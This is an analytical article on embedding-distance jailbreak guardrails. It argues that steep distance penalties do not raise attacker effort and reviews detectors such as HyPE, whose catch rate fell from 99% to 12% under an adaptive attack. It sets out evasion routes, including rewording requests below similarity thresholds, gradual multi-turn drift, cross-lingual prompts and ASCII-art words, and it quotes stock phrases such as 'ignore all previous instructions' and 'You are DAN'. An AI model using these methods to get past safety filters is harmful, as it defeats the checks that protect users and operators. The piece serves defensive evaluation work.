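# Embedding distance and attacker cost in AI guardrails

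## Guardrails that judge text by distance

An AI guardrail is a component that inspects the inputs or outputs of an AI system and allows, flags or blocks them. Most guardrails for large language models exist to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its safety training. Some also keep an assistant on topic, so that a bank's chatbot doesn't give medical advice. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists more than forty guardrails. Some look for keywords, some use a second language model to judge the text, and some turn the text into numbers and compare those with earlier examples.

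An embedding-based guardrail converts a text into a vector, measures how far the vector lies from known safe or harmful examples, and blocks the text if the distance falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The method is fast and takes fairly little compute. Some developers also call it secure, reasoning that a text far from the safe examples incurs a large penalty and must therefore take an attacker a lot of effort. Whether that follows depends on what the penalty measures.

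### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a prompt x arrives at a bank's support assistant. An encoder, a neural network trained to place similar texts close together, converts x into a vector φ(x), called its embedding. The guardrail measures the distance d from φ(x) to a reference point c, which here represents a typical customer question. A penalty function g converts d into a score, and the guardrail lets the prompt through if g(d) is at most a threshold τ.

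Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but for a two-coordinate example, suppose c is (3, 4). A question about a card limit is at (4, 3), and a long, rambling version of the same question is at (6, 8). Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, so the short question is about 1.4 from c and the long one is 5 away. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their length. By that measure the short question is 0.04 away and the long one exactly 0, because (6, 8) points in the same direction as (3, 4). Which question counts as more typical therefore depends on the metric.

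A request for a phishing email, at (4, −3), lies at a right angle to c, so its cosine distance from c is 1. With g(d) = d² and τ = 0.25, the guardrail accepts both customer questions, whose penalties are 0.0016 and 0, and blocks the phishing request, whose penalty is 1.

The choice of metric matters outside toy examples too. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, compared prompts with a database of known jailbreaks and harmless texts, and Euclidean distance did so much worse than cosine that they left its results out. (If an operator first scales every embedding to length one, the two metrics rank neighbours identically, since the squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance.)

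A threshold produces both false positives, which are harmless texts that the guardrail blocks, and false negatives, which are harmful texts that it lets through. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guardrail blocks. In the example, lowering τ to 0.001 would block the card-limit question, and raising it to 1 would let the phishing request through.

### Detectors in current use

Many deployed guardrails instead measure how close a query is to known attacks. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, embed 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and block any query whose cosine similarity to the nearest one is at least 0.66, the threshold they set for use across languages. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) recommends much the same design, with newly discovered attacks continually added to the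 database. The *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* in Kong's commercial gateway supports lists of both forbidden and permitted prompts, and the forbidden list takes precedence. According to Kong's documentation, a prompt in another language can fall below the similarity threshold and get past the forbidden list.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, use both kinds of reference point at once. They first retrain a standard sentence encoder to pull harmful and harmless texts apart. They then sort each class into clusters and take the centre of each cluster as a prototype. For a new text, the detector finds the cosine distance h to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance b to the nearest benign one, and converts the pair into a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. Their formula simplifies to

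p = 1 / (1 + e^((h − b)/T)),

and the detector blocks the text when p reaches the threshold. Only the difference between the two distances matters. The constant T, called the temperature, sets how sharply the score reacts to that difference. Take a text with h = 0.2 and b = 0.5. At T = 0.1 its score is about 0.95, and at T = 1 it is about 0.57, though the text and both distances are the same. Qiu and Li choose the temperature and the threshold by trying a range of values of each and keeping those that classify a validation set most accurately. That is a sensible way to tune a classifier, but it means that the size of the score reflects a tuning decision as well as the text.

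The detector works well on the benchmarks it was fitted to. On WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, it missed 6.6% of the harmful prompts and blocked 5.0% of the harmless ones. On the adversarial prompts of WildJailbreak, it reached 95.2% accuracy against 71.2% for Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model, although only Qiu and Li's encoder had been trained on that benchmark. Question-and-answer pairs were harder, and the detector missed 23.1% of the harmful ones. When Qiu and Li fitted the detector to one benchmark and ran it on another, it missed 26.1% of harmful texts on average and blocked 32.6% of harmless ones.

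Some teams have tested distance matching and chosen another method. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs for a production system at Uber. Matching by embeddings was the fastest, but the team rated its classification performance low, found it weak on requests unlike the stored examples, and disliked having to maintain a set of examples for every assistant. They deployed a language model as the classifier instead, with a median delay of 95 milliseconds. Galinkin and Sablotny, at NVIDIA, kept the embeddings but replaced the distance rule with a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). Their best nearest-neighbour detector missed 12.0% of jailbreaks and blocked 3.1% of harmless prompts. A random forest on a different encoder's embeddings missed 21.9% of jailbreaks but blocked only 0.9% of harmless prompts. NVIDIA's later commercial product,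 *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, is a random forest of this sort.

### What an attacker needs, and what it costs

The accepted set A contains every input that the guardrail lets through at a given threshold:

A = {x : g(d(φ(x), c)) ≤ τ}.

With several reference points, the score has more terms, but the accepted set is still the set of inputs that pass the guardrail. Let U be the set of inputs that serve the attacker. For a jailbreak, x belongs to U if the model behind the guardrail responds to it with the harmful content the attacker wanted. An attack succeeds when x is in both U and the accepted set. Wang and colleagues likewise count a jailbreak as successful when the guardrail allows the exchange and a judge finds the response harmful.

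In the bank example, the attacker might reword the phishing request as a customer's question. Suppose the new text is embedded at (0, 5). Its cosine distance from c is 0.2 and its penalty is 0.04, so the guardrail accepts it. If the model then writes the phishing email, the attack succeeds.

The attack cost K is the least that anyone must spend to get there:

K = min{C(x) : x is in both A and U}.

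C(x) is the money, time, computation or queries the attacker actually spends to find and send x. If no input lies in both sets, K is infinite.

The guardrail does not use C in its computation. The encoder takes a text, the metric takes two vectors, and g takes a single number. If one attacker writes x in a minute and another takes a month to write the same text, φ(x), d and the decision are the same for both.

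Distance still affects K because it helps determine which texts are in A. A stricter threshold removes texts from the accepted set, and the minimum over a smaller set can't be lower, so for a given attacker, tightening τ never lowers K. It may not raise K much either. Cutting τ to 0.01 in the bank example would block the reworded request and still accept both customer questions. The attacker would then need another rewording, and we can't tell from the guardrail's arithmetic whether finding one would take two more attempts or two thousand.

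C also depends on the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls it an integral part of a defence, because without one there may be no experiment that could disprove the defence's claims. In Pal and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is an outside user who can send unlimited queries and read every response but can't see the system's prompts, memory or internal tool calls. This attacker wants to extract those prompts, obtain harmful output or push the assistant outside its job. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if they can query it but know little or nothing else about it.

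Small details of access can change K without changing A. Kong's gateway returns only a generic error for a blocked request by default, but operators can configure it to also return the forbidden prompt that matched and its distance from the request. The documentation's example shows a distance of 0.12 from "How do I pick a lock?". An attacker who sees that response can tell after each blocked attempt whether the last rewording moved the request further from the forbidden prompt. Kong recommends this setting only for development and trusted internal clients, which seems right.

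### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls such a guardrail secure might mean that it separates harmful from harmless text in today's test data, that its decision is stable within some radius, or that attacking it takes a lot of resources. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false, and each needs different evidence.

Supporting the claim about test data requires labelled examples that were not used to build the detector, preferably including some from other sources. The error rates that Qiu and Li report are evidence of this kind, but such results may not hold on other prompts. Alanova and colleagues tested their detector on English prompts, with false positives limited to 1%. It caught 91.9% of attacks on a benchmark of stereotyped prompt injections but 3.3% of unsafe prompts on a more varied benchmark. Other kinds of guardrail have the same problem. Young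 (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models and found that the most accurate of them fell from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

The evidence for stability within a radius is a robustness certificate, a proof that the decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) presents a jailbreak detector with a formal guarantee, but the guarantee covers small changes to the embedding, while attackers change words. Replacing one word may shift the embedding slightly or move it well outside the certified radius, and the proof doesn't establish which texts fall inside. The radius also doesn't cover every text with the same meaning. NIST describes an attack that draws a forbidden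 word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that censors the plain word answers the drawn one, although NIST puts the semantic distance between the two prompts at "precisely zero".

Showing that an attack takes a lot of effort requires trying an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says a threat model should grant the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the right to send queries. Fixed test sets are not a substitute for adaptive attacks. The benchmarks that Qiu and Li use date from 2023 and 2024, so nobody wrote the adversarial prompts in them with the 2026 detector in mind. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a study that runs only a fixed attack on a fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness against an attacker who knows the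 defence. Developers who do try adaptive attacks on their own work often stop too early. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) by breaking thirteen published defences whose evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks.

A successful attack at cost C(x) proves that K is no higher than C(x), but a failed attack shows only that those testers found nothing with that budget. A claim that attacks have a high cost should therefore state the budget and the method. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computational effort as part of an attacker's capability, along with knowledge and constraints. The amount of effort also matters. *Obfuscated Gradients* holds that robustness has not increased if an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another.

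In *Why Your AI Agents Need a Mathematical Bouncer*, a post about the developer's own product, Davis conflates a distance-based trust score with the computation an attack requires. The product scores an AI agent's actions as 1/(1 + d + 2p), where d is a distance in hyperbolic space (a curved space in which distances grow steeply towards the edge) and p measures departure from expected behaviour. When p is zero, the score falls from 1 at the safe centre to 0.5 at d = 1 and 0.1 at d = 9. Davis concludes that an agent drifting from safe operation "pays exponentially more computational cost", but the formula produces only a trust score, and the post reports no attack and no measurement of the computation one would require. An attacker who rewords a request twenty times has to produce twenty rewordings and send twenty queries, regardless of the scores.

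## What a steeper penalty on distance changes

A guardrail with a threshold uses a text's score only to decide whether the text passes. If the operator switches to a steeper penalty on distance and converts the threshold to match, exactly the same texts pass, and an attack takes as much effort as before. Davis's argument nevertheless depends on steepness. Hyperbolic distance grows quickly near the edge of the space, and a penalty such as exp(d²) grows faster still, so a text far from the safe centre gets an enormous score.

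### Why the accepted set stays the same

Suppose a guardrail accepts every text whose distance d is at most t. Let g be a strictly increasing function, which means that g(a) < g(b) whenever a < b, and change the rule to accept a text when g(d) ≤ g(t). If d ≤ t, then g(d) ≤ g(t), so both rules accept the text. If d > t, then g(d) > g(t), so both rules block it. Therefore

{x : d(φ(x), c) ≤ t} = {x : g(d(φ(x), c)) ≤ g(t)}.

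The proof needs only that g preserves order, so it covers d², e^d and e^(d²). It also covers a score that falls with distance, such as 1/(1 + d), with the inequality reversed.

Both rules pass the same texts, and the choice of g doesn't affect which texts serve the attacker or how long they take to write, so the attack cost K is the same under both. If the guardrail displays its score, an attacker who knows g can convert that score back into d, so the steeper penalty hides no information from them.

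An operator might steepen the penalty without changing the threshold. In the bank example, d² ≤ 0.25 accepts texts up to a distance of 0.5, while e^d − 1 ≤ 0.25 accepts them only up to about 0.22. The second guardrail is stricter, but the operator could have made the first one just as strict, with the same false positives, by lowering its threshold to about 0.05. Both the steeper penalty and the lower threshold would still let through the reworded phishing request, which is at a distance of 0.2.

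### Distance in the Poincaré ball

The Poincaré ball represents hyperbolic space as the inside of an ordinary ball of radius 1. Mishne, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning*, give the distance between two points u and v as

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))),

where ‖v‖ is the ordinary length of v and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. As v approaches the edge, 1 − ‖v‖² approaches zero and the distance grows without limit. If u is the centre and v has length r, the expression in the brackets becomes (1 + r²)/(1 − r²), and the formula simplifies to

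d = ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

*Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) gives the distance from the centre in an equivalent form, 2 artanh(r), where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent.

The table applies three rules to three points. In the table and the text below, φ alone is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and φ(x) is still the encoder's output.

| Rule | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 | r = 0.999 |
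|---|---|---|---|
| d ≤ 5 | 2.94 | 5.29 | 7.60 |
| φ^(d²) ≤ 167,761 | 65 | about 717,000 | about 1.2 trillion |
| 1/(1 + d) ≥ 1/6 | 0.254 | 0.159 | 0.116 |
| Decision under all three | accept | block | block |

The thresholds match because φ²⁵ is 167,761 to the nearest whole number and 1/(1 + 5) is 1/6. The last point scores in the trillions under the second rule and 0.116 under the third, but both rules block it.

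A guardrail that measures distance from the centre of the ball also accepts the same texts with or without the hyperbolic formula, provided the encoder places them at the same points. The hyperbolic distance from the centre, d = ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), increases with the straight-line distance r, so the rule d ≤ 5 is the same as r ≤ 0.987.

Hyperbolic and straight-line distance can rank texts differently when the reference point is not at the centre. Suppose the reference point is 0.5 along a radius, and compare the centre with a point at 0.9 on the same radius. The outer point is closer in a straight line (0.4 against 0.5), but the centre is closer in hyperbolic distance (1.10 against 1.85). Choosing between these metrics can therefore change which texts pass, while choosing between d and exp(d²) can't. The operator has to test whether the change helps.

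Mishne and colleagues note that the volume of a hyperbolic ball grows exponentially with its radius, so an accepted region around the centre takes up only a small share of the space. In two dimensions, a disc of radius 5 covers about 0.07% of the area of a disc of radius 12.2. Such a small region would be good protection against an attacker who picked points at random, but real attackers write texts, and the encoder determines where those land. If it places a reworded harmful request among ordinary customer questions, the empty space around them makes no difference.

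### The claim in its pure form

The product in Issac Davis's post is SCBE-AETHERMOORE, a small open-source project that Davis builds in Port Angeles, Washington. It converts a text into six coordinates, places the result in the Poincaré ball and reaches a decision through a 14-layer pipeline. Davis tells security teams that the cost of any adversarial drift is O(exp(d²)), meaning that it grows in proportion to exp(d²), and calls such drift "infeasible, not just impractical". The page for an older release of the package, 3.3.0, goes further, promising zero false positives and a bouncer that "can't be fooled by prompt injection".

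An attacker trying to get a harmful request past the guardrail has to bring it close enough to the safe centre to pass, and every penalty function in the table is at its mildest there. Davis instead pictures the attacker moving towards the boundary, where each further step adds more distance than the last. Davis objects to rule-based guardrails because each attempt takes an attacker the same effort, but that's equally true here, even if a blocked attempt scores in the trillions.

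In January 2026 the project published a technical review of its own work (AetherMoore, 2026), with Anthropic's model Claude as the reviewer. The review found that a draft had conflated a cost function with cryptographic hardness. A hardness assumption says that some mathematical problem takes too much computation to solve. According to the review, R^(d²), where R is a constant such as φ, is a cost function for governance decisions and involves no such assumption; the project's security comes from its standard cryptographic components. The review corrects a real error, but the replacement wording still says that deviations incur rapidly increasing computational costs, and the function doesn't impose any.

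Two documents from February drop more of the claim. *SCBE-AETHERMOORE Claims Audit v4* (Davis, 2026) describes R^(d²) as "not a security barrier". SCBE's *Claims Evidence Ledger* (2026), which calls the penalty the Harmonic Wall, lists it as "Cost function, not barrier" and notes that the production system uses a bounded version.

The audit also compared hyperbolic and Euclidean distance using AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless input. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to them doesn't change it. On synthetic embeddings, hyperbolic and Euclidean distance from the centre both scored 0.667. Davis lists the claim that hyperbolic distance is superior as disproven and gives the same mathematical reason. In another test, which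 used a centroid of three points, Euclidean distance did better by 5% to 23%.

Davis's best results in the audit come from other signals. Three of them check an input's phase, its timing and the numerical traces it leaves in the pipeline. Combined, they reached an average AUC of 0.9942 over six types of attack, with 50 trials each. Those attacks include replayed messages and inputs with the wrong frequency, and the results are little evidence of how well the signals would detect reworded prompts. The audit lists as still to do a test of phase and distance on embeddings from a real sentence encoder.

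### What the scores do in the released package

The released package makes its decisions with the bounded score from Davis's post, 1/(1 + d + 2p). According to the project's page in the Python package registry, SCBE-AETHERMOORE's *Hyperbolic Geometry AI Safety Framework with 14-Layer Architecture*, the package allows text that scores at least 0.75, quarantines it for review if it scores from 0.45 up to 0.75, escalates it from 0.20 up to 0.45, and blocks it below 0.20.

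When p is zero, a score of 0.75 corresponds to a distance of one third. φ^(d²) is 1.05 at that distance and 1 at the centre, so an attacker whose text passes this rule has incurred a penalty of at most 1.05, even if the function would reach a trillion near the edge. The project had already encountered this flatness when an automated test that checked for dramatic growth at small distances failed. Aethermoore's *Harmonic Scaling & Hyperbolic Geometry Bug Fixes* (2026) records that the fix was to relax the test. With e as the base, the function is about 55 at a distance of 2 and 8,103 at 3, but only 1.28 at 0.5.

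In the registry page's example, the prompt "ignore all previous instructions" gets a score of 0.385, and the guardrail escalates it. The page lists d = 0 and p = 0.8, so the whole reduction in the score came from p and none from the hyperbolic distance d.

The same page compares three attack prompts before and after the project added a trained component that maps sentence embeddings to its six coordinates. The cost of "Bypass safety filter" rose from 1.20 to 21.54, and the guardrail allowed it both times. The cost of "Ignore all instructions" rose from 1.81 to 16.20, and the decision changed from allow to quarantine. The guardrail can't have been applying a single threshold to that cost, because it quarantined a prompt at 16.20 and allowed one at 21.54. The third prompt, "You are DAN", a well-known jailbreak opening, went from 19.80 to 69.70 and from allow to deny. The new component seems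 to have helped, since it changed the texts' coordinates.

The project tested its screen on 56 paraphrased attacks and 32 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The results appear in *scbe-aethermoore*, the software security company Socket's copy of the README for release 4.3.1, last updated in July 2026. The default screen caught 50% of the attacks and flagged 28% of the harmless prompts. Adding an optional classifier, a fine-tuned language model from the company ProtectAI, raised these figures to 93% and 34%, or 24 more attacks caught and two more harmless prompts flagged. The project credits the gain to "the fine-tuned classifier, not the geometry".

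On 91 attacks from the project's own collection, the geometric method detected 74.2%, against 76.7% for a fine-tuned classifier. Davis acknowledges in the README that the project developed the pipeline against those same attacks. The method flagged none of 15 harmless prompts, but Davis warns that this is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to roughly 20%. The project's stronger result is that its guardrail blocked or escalated 171 of 173 adversarial prompts from Petri, an auditing tool by Anthropic, but those prompts are fixed and nobody adapted them to this guardrail.

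The README that Socket reproduces still opens with the claim that adversarial inputs cost exponentially more the further they drift from safe operation. This is true by definition if "cost" means the output of R^(d²), but whether an attacker's effort grows this way has not been measured.

### When the penalty is one signal among several

The equivalence holds for a threshold on distance alone. It can fail once the guardrail combines the penalty with something else.

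In the project's older mathematical design, for example, SCBE computes a base risk between 0 and 1 from several warning signals, then multiplies it by R^(d²). Suppose one text has a base risk of 0.4 at a distance of 1, and another has a base risk of 0.1 at a distance of 2. With R = φ, the results are 0.65 and 0.69, so the second text looks riskier. With a gentler multiplier, 1 + d, the results are 0.8 and 0.3, so the first looks much riskier. A threshold between the two scores would block a different text in each case.

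A steeper penalty gives distance more weight relative to the other signals, which helps if distance is the more reliable signal and hurts if it isn't. It can raise or lower K, and the operator can find out which only by attacking both versions of the guardrail.

SCBE-AETHERMOORE's *Complex Systems Analysis Style Guide* (2026) lists four penalty formulas in the project's code: the bounded score, exp(d²), R^(d²) and R·π^(φd). It recommends the squared-exponent formulas for enforcement and the last one for early warning, because π^(φd) is proportionally more sensitive at small distances. With R = e, this holds below d = 0.93. The difference could matter to a person watching the score on a dashboard or to a system that combines it with other signals. If p is zero and the guardrail applies one threshold, all four formulas lead to the same decisions once the operator converts the threshold. The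 guide also warns against using one symbol for several formulas, which seems wise because H has caused a lot of confusion in this project.

### Penalties in training

Steepness also matters during training, which adjusts the encoder according to the slope of the penalty. Suppose two examples are at distances 1 and 3 from where they should be. If the penalty is d, both get equal weight in the adjustment. If it is d², the far example gets three times the weight of the near one, and if it is e^d, about 7.4 times. The three penalties rank the examples identically but produce different encoders, which place new texts differently, so the same rule can end up accepting different texts.

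The curvature of the space also affects learning. Distances are enormous near the edge of the Poincaré ball, but training there can barely move a point. Mishne and colleagues show that for a point at a small gap δ from the edge, the gradient in the ball's coordinates shrinks in proportion to δ². At δ = 10⁻⁸, about 19 units from the centre, an update is roughly as small as the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, and training gets stuck.

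Training can also inflate distances. *The Implicit Bias of Hyperbolic Representation Learning for Multiclass Data* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, embeddings move towards the edge, with a distance from the centre of about ½ ln t after training time t. By that formula, training ten times as long adds roughly 1.15 to the distance. A penalty of e^d would then more than triple, even though the same text is no harder to write. Near the edge, the information that separates the classes is mainly in the embedding's direction, so a guardrail that used only distance from the centre would discard most of it.

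### Scores that add up over a conversation

Some systems score a whole conversation or chain of actions. If such a system penalizes each step by its distance from the previous one and adds up the penalties, the shape of g determines whether an attacker gets a lower total penalty from one large jump or many small steps. The table shows the total penalty for covering a distance of 4 in a straight line.

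| Penalty per step | One step of 4 | Four steps of 1 | Sixteen steps of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √d | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| d | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| d² | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| e^d − 1 | 53.6 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| φ^(d²) | 2,207 | 6.5 | 16.5 |

Under e^d − 1, the penalty is 53.6 for the single jump and 6.9 in total for the four steps. Splitting a move into equal parts lowers the total under any strictly convex penalty (one whose slope keeps rising) that is zero at distance zero. Under d², an attacker can bring the total as close to zero as they like by taking more, smaller steps. A steep penalty of this kind therefore favours gradual drift, which is how many attacks on chatbots already work.

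The last row behaves differently because φ^(d²) equals 1 even when the distance is zero. Every step therefore adds a fixed penalty, and past four steps these penalties outweigh the reduction from taking smaller steps. A fixed penalty or a concave one such as √d discourages gradual drift more than a steeper curve does, but the fixed penalty also accumulates in long, harmless conversations, and √d penalizes a sudden jump only lightly.

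The result reverses if each turn's distance is measured from the safe centre. If four turns end at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the penalties under e^d − 1 add up to 80.8, compared with 53.6 for going straight to 4. This type of guardrail therefore penalises gradual drift, but only if the encoder places the drifting turns farther from the centre.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) observes that most safety mechanisms judge each exchange in isolation, so every turn can stay below the threshold while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. Making the penalty for each turn steeper wouldn't fix that, by the proof above. The paper instead trains a detector to score the conversation as it develops. After training only on synthetic conversations, the detector reached an AUC of 0.919 on 750 gradually escalating attacks by people and 222 harmless conversations. All of these had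 just three user turns, so the result doesn't show how well the detector handles slower drift.

### Scores that trigger a real charge

A steep penalty can raise an attacker's costs directly if the system imposes it on the user as a fee, a delay or a computational puzzle. Suppose a request at distance d has to wait e^d − 1 seconds. The wait is 1.7 seconds at a distance of 1, 54 seconds at 4, and about six hours at 10. If the wait were d seconds instead, the request at distance 10 would wait ten seconds. A penalty imposed this way is part of C(x), so its shape affects C(x) even if the guardrail never blocks anything.

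The penalty still depends on distance, whether or not the text is harmful. An attacker who rewords a request to bring it to a distance of 1 waits 1.7 seconds per attempt, while an honest user with an unusual question at a distance of 4 waits almost a minute. To judge whether such a system raises K, an evaluator would need to know how close to the centre a working attack can get.

SCBE-AETHERMOORE has the outline of such a design. Its *Core Mathematical Specification (Replication Edition)* requires more proofs from a caller as risk increases. A request that the system rates as low-risk needs only a key, a medium-risk request also needs a policy approval, and a high-risk request needs both plus an external approval. Getting an external approval could be a serious obstacle. But the requirements change only between tiers, so a steeper penalty adds nothing within a tier.

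### Numerical limits on distance

In software, distance in the Poincaré ball can't grow to infinity. Mishne and colleagues show that a point with length 1 − 10⁻ᵏ is about k·ln 10 + ln 2 from the centre. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds the length to exactly 1 when k is around 16, so the largest distance from the centre it can represent is about 38. Many programs reduce this maximum by clipping, or pulling any point beyond a chosen length back to that length. Clipping at 0.99999 (k = 5) limits the distance from the centre to about 12.2.

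SCBE clips its points in this way and proves that the resulting risk score is bounded. With the cap at 0.99999, a reference point at the centre and R = φ, the penalty can't exceed about 1.4 × 10³¹, and everything beyond the cap gets the same score. If an operator set the distance threshold at 13, the guardrail would accept every possible input. The "implementation-safe" penalty in AETHERMOORE's specification, 1 + α·tanh(βd), levels off much sooner. It never exceeds 1 + α, and each further unit of distance adds less than the one before.

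Clipping is usually a sensible precaution. *Emotion Collider* (2026), which presents a model for recognising sentiment, caps the length of embeddings at 0.95, or a distance of about 3.7 in a ball of curvature −1. The cap affects a median of 0.08% of embeddings. *The Implicit Bias of Hyperbolic Representation Learning* argues that classification doesn't need very large distances, because clipping preserves an embedding's direction.

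Some trained models have no embeddings near the steep region. *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?* (2026) trains hyperbolic embeddings of bird photographs, clipping distances at 20 during training. The longest embeddings on its two datasets have lengths of 0.362 and 0.398, in balls of radius 0.71 and 3.16. Adjusted for curvature, both are about 0.8 from the centre, where φ^(d²) is 1.36.

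## Hyperbolic prompt detectors under attack

Hyperbolic space could still improve a guardrail by changing how its encoder learns. The strongest published evidence for this comes from HySAC, an encoder for images and text, and HyPE, a prompt detector that uses HySAC's embeddings. HyPE beats or ties five other detectors on every benchmark in its developers' main comparison. But when the developers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 99% to 12%. They argue that the prompts that got through had lost most of their harmful content, and they show examples, but they didn't measure this independently.

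### How HySAC orders safe and unsafe content

HySAC starts from CLIP, a widely used model that places images and captions in a shared space, so that a photo of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog". To build it, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, 2025) retrained CLIP on ViSU, a dataset of 165,000 groups that each contain a safe image, its caption, and an unsafe version of both. For example, a caption about a tiled bathroom has an unsafe counterpart with blood in it.

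Training is meant to place safe captions closest to the centre of hyperbolic space, followed by safe images, unsafe captions and finally unsafe images. Hyperbolic models usually represent hierarchies by placing general things near the centre and specific things farther out. Poppi and colleagues treat a caption as more general than an image, and unsafe content as a more specific version of its safe counterpart.

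One part of the training pulls matching images and captions together and pushes the others apart. Another part uses cones. Every embedding q has a cone that opens away from the centre, with a half-angle of

ω(q) = arcsin(2K / (√κ · ‖q‖)),

where K is 0.1, −κ is the curvature of the space and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The cone gets narrower as q moves outwards. Training penalizes a safe image that lies outside its caption's cone, an unsafe caption that lies outside the safe image's cone, and an unsafe image that lies outside the unsafe caption's cone. After training, the four kinds of content form four separate peaks when plotted by distance from the centre. Ordinary CLIP shows no such separation between safe and unsafe content.

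HySAC can use this arrangement to redirect a search by moving an unsafe query straight towards the centre until it reaches the safe region, then looking for the nearest match. When Poppi and colleagues searched a mixture of safe and unsafe images with unsafe captions, HySAC ranked the right safe image first 30.5% of the time. The rate was 2.0% for CLIP and 8.0% for Safe-CLIP, an earlier model trained on the same dataset to unlearn unsafe concepts.

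Distance from the centre also works as an image classifier, but its accuracy is sensitive to the threshold. HySAC correctly classified 99.5% of 1,000 nude images at a threshold of 0.52, 89.2% at 0.53 and 59.6% at 0.54. On a mixed set of 442 safe and unsafe images, it classified 78.9% correctly at 0.53.

These thresholds are far from the steep edge of the space. HySAC learns its own curvature κ, which the training code caps at 10, so a threshold of 0.53 is equivalent to a distance of at most 1.7 in the Poincaré ball of the previous section. At that distance, φ^(d²) is below 4. HySAC's use of hyperbolic space therefore doesn't make unsafe images astronomically distant.

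### A single radius around harmless prompts

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, built HyPE to screen prompts for image generators and image search. It takes HySAC's text encoder as it is and learns just one number, a radius R. If a prompt's embedding is within R of the centre, HyPE accepts it. To find R, the team minimised

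½R² + (1/(nν)) · Σ max(0, dᵢ − R)

over n harmless prompts, where dᵢ is the distance of prompt i from the centre. The first term favours a small radius, and the second penalizes every harmless prompt that the radius leaves out. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best radius leaves out a share of roughly νR. Maljkovic and colleagues set ν to 0.0325, so a radius of 0.6, for example, would leave out about 2% of the harmless training prompts. A larger ν shrinks the radius, which catches more harmful prompts and blocks more harmless ones.

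HyPE learns R from harmless prompts alone, which is how the paper describes the whole detector's training. But HySAC's encoder had already learned from ViSU's unsafe captions, and the team chose ν using a validation set that included harmful prompts. HyPE therefore depends on labelled harmful examples as much as an ordinary classifier does. Its best result is also on ViSU's test set.

The table compares HyPE with the best of the other five detectors on each benchmark. It gives F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, except for benchmarks that contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, where it gives accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

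| Benchmark | Measure | HyPE | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU | F1 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| MMA | F1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| SneakyPrompt | F1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| adv-MMA (attacked prompts) | F1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| adv-ViSU (attacked prompts) | F1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| NSFW56k (harmful only) | accuracy | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| I2P* (harmful only) | accuracy | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| COCO (harmless only) | accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 |

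None of the other five detectors is as consistent as HyPE. Detoxify, for instance, reaches an F1 of 0.92 on MMA but catches only 3% of the harmful prompts in I2P*. HyPE is a good detector on these benchmarks, and running it on top of the encoder takes very little compute.

HyPE missed 34% of the 340 prompts in I2P*. On SneakyPrompt, its precision was only 0.68, so it blocked about 44% of the harmless prompts. Those prompts are hard cases, such as one describing a woman in red lingerie dancing with a man. When Maljkovic and colleagues translated ViSU into Spanish, French and Italian, F1 fell to 0.81 in all three languages. The precision figures imply that HyPE blocked between 24% and 33% of harmless prompts in those languages, compared with 2% in English.

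The two attacked benchmarks are less demanding than they look. For adv-MMA, the attack searched for odd-looking text whose HySAC embedding resembles that of a harmful prompt. A successful attack also copies the embedding's distance from the centre, so HyPE would be expected to catch most of these prompts, and it caught 93%. For adv-ViSU, the attack replaced sensitive words with fragments until a simple word filter let the prompt through. HyPE missed a third of these prompts, even though the attack wasn't aimed at it.

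### The adaptive attack and the developers' reply

Maljkovic and colleagues then designed an attack against HyPE itself. The attacker knows the encoder, the centre and the radius. Starting from a harmful target prompt, the attack searches for new text that is similar to the target and lies inside the radius. A weight λ sets how much the second criterion counts. The team ran the attack on 1,000 prompts from ViSU.

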